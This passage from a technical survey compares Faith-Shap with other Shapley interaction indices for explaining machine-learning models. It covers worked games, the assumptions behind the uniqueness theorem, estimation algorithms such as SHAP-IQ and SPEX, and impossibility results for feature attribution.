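The unanimity game for three features, where v = 1 if all three are present and v = 0 otherwise, can be solved by hand. With ℓ = 2, let x be the score of each feature and y the score of each pair. The fit must be exact for the full coalition, so 3x + 3y = 1, or y = 1/3 − x. The weight formula gives 1/3 for each of the six coalitions of one or two features.

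A coalition's fitted value is the sum of the scores of all groups inside it. If each single feature has score x and each pair has score y, the fitted value is x for one feature and 2x + y = x + 1/3 for two. The true values are both 0, so the fit minimizes x² + (x + 1/3)². This gives x = −1/6 and y = 1/2, the same values as the closed form. The table compares the indices.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Fitted value, two features (true value 0) | Fitted value, all three (true value 1) |
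|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 5/2 |

Faith-Shap's total squared error is 1/6, half of Shapley–Taylor's 1/3, but it achieves this by giving a negative score to features that never lower v. The pair scores sum to 3/2, which is too much, and the single-feature scores sum to −1/2, which brings the total down to 1. Such coefficients would not be surprising in a regression. But Tsai and colleagues also describe the score an efficient index gives a group as that group's contribution to the total, which makes −1/6 hard to justify for a feature that never lowers v.

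If coalitions of one feature have weight w₁ and coalitions of two have weight w₂, the score is x = −w₂ / (3(w₁ + w₂)), which is negative for any positive weights. Every symmetric and efficient index based on this kind of fit therefore has the same problem in this game. Shapley–Taylor's x = 0 would require w₂ = 0, which the definition rules out.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Shapley–Taylor also satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, so Theorem 19 shows that Faith-Shap is unique only among indices defined by a least-squares fit. Being such a fit is a fifth requirement, which plays the same role in the proof as the recursive axiom or the unanimity-game axiom in the earlier theorems. Tsai and colleagues defend this requirement as more natural, because Shapley values already meet it and users want explanations that are faithful to the model. They slightly softened their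 criticism of the alternative axioms, which they called less "natural" in the preprint and "possibly stringent" in the abstract of the final version, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

The defense is reasonable but not decisive. A Shapley value is both an average of marginal contributions and a coefficient in a best fit. These two descriptions give the same number for single features but different numbers for groups. The Shapley interaction index extends the first description and Faith-Shap the second, and the four axioms give no reason to prefer either. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) listed Faith-Shap among the existing definitions and still described a unique Shapley interaction index as "an open research question".

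Two objections that Dhamdhere and colleagues had raised against the Shapley interaction index also apply to Faith-Shap. In one of their examples, which has three features, v is the number of features present, plus c if all three are present. They expected each feature to score 1. To make the Shapley interaction index efficient, they subtracted half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two members. This leaves each feature with a score of 1 − c/6 (they print 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6), which is negative when c exceeds 6. Faith-Shap gives the same scores.

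Their other example is a majority vote among three features, where v = 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they considered unreasonable for a game based entirely on interaction. Faith-Shap also gives every pair zero, and gives each feature 1/3. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each feature zero, which matches their intuition, but its squared error is again twice that of Faith-Shap. So the index that best approximates v does not always give the individual scores that are easiest to interpret.

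*High Dimensional Model Explanations (2020)* argues for a further axiom, monotonicity. If a change to the model increases a group's discrete derivatives, the group's score should not fall. Faith-Shap satisfies this for groups of the maximum order, because their scores are averages of discrete derivatives with positive weights. Scores for smaller groups can violate it. For example, when v changes from always 0 to the three-feature unanimity game, no feature's marginal contributions fall, but each feature's score drops from 0 to −1/6.

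### Alternatives and replies

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced n-Shapley values, which also restore efficiency but don't require a least-squares argument. Here n is the maximum order. Groups of n features keep their Shapley interaction scores, and smaller groups receive corrections that make the scores sum to the total. For n = 2, the corrected score of a feature is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of the pairs that contain it, the same adjustment that Dhamdhere and colleagues had considered.

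In the three-feature example, this gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for each feature and 1/2 for each pair, the same values as Faith-Shap. The two methods differ in the four-feature unanimity game, where n-Shapley values are −1/4 per feature and 1/3 per pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10. The weighted squared error is about 6% higher for n-Shapley values, so they approximate v almost as well in this game.

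The gap between the scores grows with the size of the interaction. In a unanimity game for 20 features, the n-Shapley pair scores sum to 10 and the single-feature scores to −9. The Faith-Shap totals are about 2.7 and −1.7, and the pair total stays below 3 however many features there are. These smaller totals are an advantage of Faith-Shap, although neither set of scores is easy to read as a division of a total of 1.

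Bordt and von Luxburg also showed that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the same scores, the Möbius coefficients, if v is off-manifold and the model is a sum of terms that each involve at most ℓ features. The indices differ only in how they treat interactions among more than ℓ features. Such interactions are common. For example, a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on very large groups of features.

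The most direct reply on the least-squares view is *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024), which proved that the Shapley interaction scores of pairs also solve a weighted least-squares problem. For larger groups, it offers a conjecture that was checked numerically. It approximates v in stages, first summing the Shapley values of the features in a coalition, then subtracting half the score of every pair with only one member in the coalition. The n-Shapley values give the same approximation. The result for pairs is consistent with Theorem 19, which covers fits that choose the scores of all groups at once, but it shows that Faith-Shap is not the only index connected to least squares.

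They also criticized Faith-Shap because its scores depend on the maximum order, ℓ. In the three-feature example, each feature scores 1/3 with ℓ = 1, −1/6 with ℓ = 2 and 0 with ℓ = 3, so the sign depends on a setting the user picks. Single-feature n-Shapley values change in the same way here, but the Shapley interaction scores used to compute them stay fixed. Tsai and colleagues present this dependence as a strength, because an index's scores can sum to the same total for every ℓ only if the index takes ℓ into account. Fumagalli and colleagues note that, for interactions below the maximum order, there is no known formula for Faith-Shap in terms of discrete derivatives.

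An index can avoid negative scores of this kind by measuring something other than interaction. In *Joint Shapley values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) let groups as well as single features join a coalition, and scored each group by its average marginal contribution when all its members arrive together. Their versions of the Shapley axioms yield a unique index for each maximum order without relying on a fit. All the weights are non-negative, so a feature that never lowers v can't score below zero. In the three-feature example with ℓ = 2, each feature gets 5/18 and each pair 1/18. However, a pair can also get a positive score when its members don't interact. If there are three features and v is the number present, each pair scores 4/9, whereas Faith-Shap gives each feature 1 and each pair zero.

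## 2022 to 2026: testing and computing Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues supported Faith-Shap with two small games whose rules are fully known, a comparison of the computation required, and explanations of a language model's classifications of film reviews.

### The game of eleven workers

The main game is the task for eleven people described earlier, with a penalty p for each pair:

v(S) = |S| − p × |S|(|S| − 1)/2 if S has at least two workers, and 0 otherwise

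The penalty p represents the chance that two workers fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, all eleven workers produce 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units. If the maximum order ℓ is 2, Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, while Shapley–Taylor gives each worker 0 and each pair 0.1.

Faith-Shap's pair score is a weighted average of discrete derivatives. For two workers joining a coalition T, the derivative is 2 − p if T is empty, −1 − p if T has one member and −p if T is larger. The weight is 1/22 for the empty coalition and 1/110 for each of the nine coalitions with one other worker. All the weights sum to 1, so the score is

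−p + 2/22 − 9/110 = 1/110 − p

The special rule for lone workers therefore almost cancels out. By efficiency, each worker gets 10.5/11, or about 0.95, whatever p is. The table compares a team's output with the sum of the scores inside it, for p = 0.1.

| Workers in the team | True output | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.82 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.86 | 1 |
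| 8 | 5.2 | 5.09 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Faith-Shap's predictions are within 0.14 of the true output for every team of two or more, but it predicts 0.95 for a lone worker, who produces nothing. Tsai and colleagues regard a positive pair score as misleading because more pairs mean more friction. But Shapley–Taylor's pair score of 0.1 has some basis, since two people produce 1.9 units together and nothing separately.

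Tsai and colleagues built the game to show this contrast, and its one exception falls on lone workers, where it hurts Shapley–Taylor most.

Their second game has the same design. Each of eleven family members can run a wind turbine that earns 3 units. Building x turbines costs x + 2 ln(x + 1), so each additional turbine costs less than the one before. But a member acting alone uses a turbine the family already owns and pays nothing. Shapley–Taylor gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29. Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair 0.07, and its positive pair score reflects the falling cost. (The paper's formula for v reverses the sign of the logarithm, but its scores match the cost given here.) In both games, Shapley–Taylor is better for finding out what one person achieves alone.

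### Estimating scores from a sample of coalitions

Computing exact scores for a trained model generally requires evaluating v on all 2ᵈ coalitions. Tsai and colleagues instead draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Faith-Shap weights, and run the model on each. They then fit the scores by least squares, matching v exactly at the full and empty coalitions. They assume that few interactions matter, so they penalize the absolute size of the scores, which pushes many of them to zero.

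They tested this on two models. One was BERT, a language model that they used to predict whether a film review was positive, applied to reviews of 15 words. The other was a tree-based model that predicted the success of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls from 17 features. They counted how many coalitions each method had to evaluate before the average squared error of the pair scores fell below 0.001:

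| Index | Film reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All coalitions, for comparison | 32,768 | 131,072 |

The comparison covers only scores of the maximum order. Tsai and colleagues left out single-feature scores because Shapley–Taylor's are trivial to compute. The comparison therefore omits an advantage of Shapley–Taylor, which needs only 16 evaluations to compute its 15 single-word scores.

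The test also doesn't isolate the index, because each one had its own target and its own estimator. For the two rival indices, the researchers drew random orders of the features and averaged the resulting discrete derivatives. With 15 words, one order requires 121 coalition values for Shapley–Taylor and yields one derivative for each of the 105 pairs. For the Shapley interaction index, an order requires 30 values and covers only the 14 adjacent pairs. In Faith-Shap's regression, every coalition value helps to determine all the scores. Only Faith-Shap used the penalty, and an absolute error threshold is easier to reach for an index whose true scores are small. Faith-Shap also did best on a second measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the share of the ten largest pair scores that each method found.

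In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues introduced SHAP-IQ, a method for estimating all three indices. It rewrites a score as a weighted sum of v(T) over all coalitions T. The weight depends only on the size of T and on how many members of the scored group T contains, so one model evaluation can update every score. In a test on a language model, using 14-word reviews and groups of three words, SHAP-IQ clearly did better than sampling random orders for Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index, but the regression did better for Faith-Shap. On an artificial game with 30 features and 50 random interactions, SHAP-IQ did better than the regression.

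These results suggest that much of the gap in 2022 came from sampling random orders. Tsai and colleagues had presented the regression as a key advantage of their index over other indices. That advantage shrank again in 2024, when KernelSHAP-IQ provided a regression for the Shapley interaction index.

For Faith-Shap, SHAP-IQ covers only groups of the maximum order, the only ones with a known formula in terms of discrete derivatives. It has proven error bounds, which Tsai and colleagues left to future work for their regression.

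### What the film reviews show

Tsai and colleagues also explained BERT's predictions for individual reviews, using 4,000 sampled coalitions for each. In a positive review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" scored +0.818, although each word scored negatively by itself. In a negative review, "only" and "good" each scored positively, but the pair scored −0.375. In a third review, whose writer "got a headache instead", the pair "headache" and "instead" scored +0.396 because the two negative words together lowered the model's output by less than the sum of their separate scores.

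These are sensible readings of the sentences, but the researchers selected the sentences as interesting cases. They did not study whether such scores help people understand or predict the model. They also found similar interactions with all three indices, so the examples do not favor Faith-Shap's pair scores over the others. They claimed an advantage for Faith-Shap in the scores for single words, which Shapley–Taylor bases on one-word reviews.

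The dispute over absent features also applies here, because the value function deletes absent words and BERT's inputs therefore include fragments that no reviewer would write. A score of +0.818 partly reflects how BERT handles those fragments.

### Exact scores for up to about 25 features

In *TT-FSI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present a much faster algorithm for computing exact Faith-Shap scores from a complete list of coalition values. In Faith-Shap's closed form, the share of a larger coalition's Möbius coefficient that goes to a group depends only on the sizes of the two sets. The algorithm can therefore process the features one at a time, keeping two running counts, instead of handling every pair of sets separately.

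With ℓ = 3 and 14 features, the calculation took 25 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds for the exact mode of an existing software library and 7 seconds for a direct implementation of the formula. With 20 features it took 7.95 seconds. With only 16 features, the library ran out of memory and the direct implementation took more than an hour.

The algorithm still needs all 2ᵈ values of v, which Kim and Lee say limits it to about 25 features. With 20 features, a language model that took a tenth of a second for each of the 1,048,576 coalitions would need 29 hours to produce the values, and converting them into scores would take 8 seconds. Kim and Lee report that their exact method is faster than two sampling methods at 14 features, but sampling is useful mainly because it avoids most of the model evaluations. The algorithm is better suited to small tabular models and to checking the accuracy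 of estimators.

Other researchers have found new uses for the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) lets the user choose which groups to include in the fit, instead of all groups up to a given size, and then recovers ordinary Shapley values from the result. Fitting interactions first can improve the estimates of these values. In the workers' game, for example, each worker has a score of 0.95 and belongs to ten pairs that score −0.091 each. Adding half of each pair score to the worker's own score gives 0.5, the worker's Shapley value.

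*shapiq* (2024) measured how well different indices approximate v under the Shapley weights, and found that including pairs gave a much better fit than single-feature scores alone across several machine-learning applications.

### Language models with hundreds of inputs

A 512-word film review has 130,816 pairs of words and more than 22 million triples, so a regression with one unknown for each group soon becomes impractical. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put the practical limit of existing interaction indices, including Faith-Shap, at around 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000. It assumes that a few interactions determine most of the output, and it uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide so that it can identify those interactions without listing every candidate.

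They tested it on film reviews and on two question-answering datasets, using a small version of Meta's Llama model for the questions. On long inputs, the approximation reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods did. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it found the double negative "never fails", while single-feature methods gave both words positive scores.

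Kang and colleagues included Faith-Shap as a baseline on shorter inputs, but their measure of accuracy put it at a disadvantage. They hid random sets of words and weighted every coalition equally. In a long text, nearly all coalitions contain about half of the words, whereas Faith-Shap's weights favor very small and very large coalitions. Equal weights define Faith-Banzhaf, which came close to SPEX when it included large enough groups, though the computation required grew rapidly. The test therefore shows that Faith-Shap requires a lot of computation for long texts, but the test is a poor guide to how well Faith-Shap achieves its own goal.

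SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. The researchers noticed that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups inside it usually do too. Decision trees learn this pattern easily, so the researchers trained a set of trees to predict the language model's output from which words were present, then extracted the strongest interactions from the trees. On four datasets, with up to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a single-feature regression.

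They could not run the standard estimators for Faith-Shap at this scale. However, they give a formula that converts their fitted function into Faith-Shap scores, so the index can still be computed indirectly for long texts. These scores are exact for the fitted function, which keeps only the strongest interactions in the trees, but their accuracy for the language model depends on how closely that function approximates it.

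Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, tried to correct the errors of such an imitation. Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on sampled coalitions, but it computes exact interaction scores for the full trees. It then uses a method like SHAP-IQ to estimate interaction scores for the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions, and adds these to the trees' scores. The correction helps most with fewer than 30 features. With more features, its random error can outweigh the benefit, especially for groups of three or more.

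Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP estimated the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices more accurately than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The method also applies to Faith-Shap and any other index that is a suitable weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, but the gain in accuracy may differ for these indices.

In one experiment, Thies and colleagues did use an index from the least-squares family, Faith-Banzhaf. They computed its scores for pairs to explain how CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, combines image patches and words. On 200 captioned photographs, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX or the regression that earlier researchers had used, when all three methods used the same number of model runs.

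### Impossibility theorems for single-feature scores

An accurate estimate is of little use if the score doesn't answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied questions about what happens when one feature changes slightly, such as whether a higher credit score would raise a rejected loan applicant's chance of approval.

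Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is "complete" if its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline data, which is a form of efficiency. It is "linear" if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Suppose a user has to decide between two possible behaviors of the model near x, such as rising and falling, using only the scores from such a method. For any decision rule, the guaranteed rate of correct answers in the first case plus the guaranteed rate in the second is at most 1, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

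An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 0 and the baseline data be spread evenly between −1 and 1. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both output 0 at the input and average 0 over the data. Completeness then gives the feature a score of zero in both, although one model's output rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. The general proof constructs such pairs for any input and any two local behaviors by adjusting the models away from the input, where the baseline data still affect the score. It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for these adjustments, as neural networks usually are.

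With ℓ = 1, Faith-Shap is the Shapley value, so the theorem applies when v is Bshap or the many-baseline variant, but not automatically for other value functions. CES is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, since it gave 0.15 to a feature that the model ignores in the earlier two-feature example. JBshap is not complete, because its scores sum to a change in f·p. Both may still be unreliable for such questions, even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

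The theorem also doesn't cover Faith-Shap with ℓ of 2 or more, because Bilodeau and colleagues consider only methods that give each feature a single score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different negative result for single-feature scores, which holds even for simple models with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features, but that result supports the paper's own type of neural network and isn't about interaction indices.

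Because a worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether a feature's score could predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods based on the model's behavior near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images.

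People use Shapley values to predict the effect of a small change, although they were designed only to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. In one example, a user wants to know whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.
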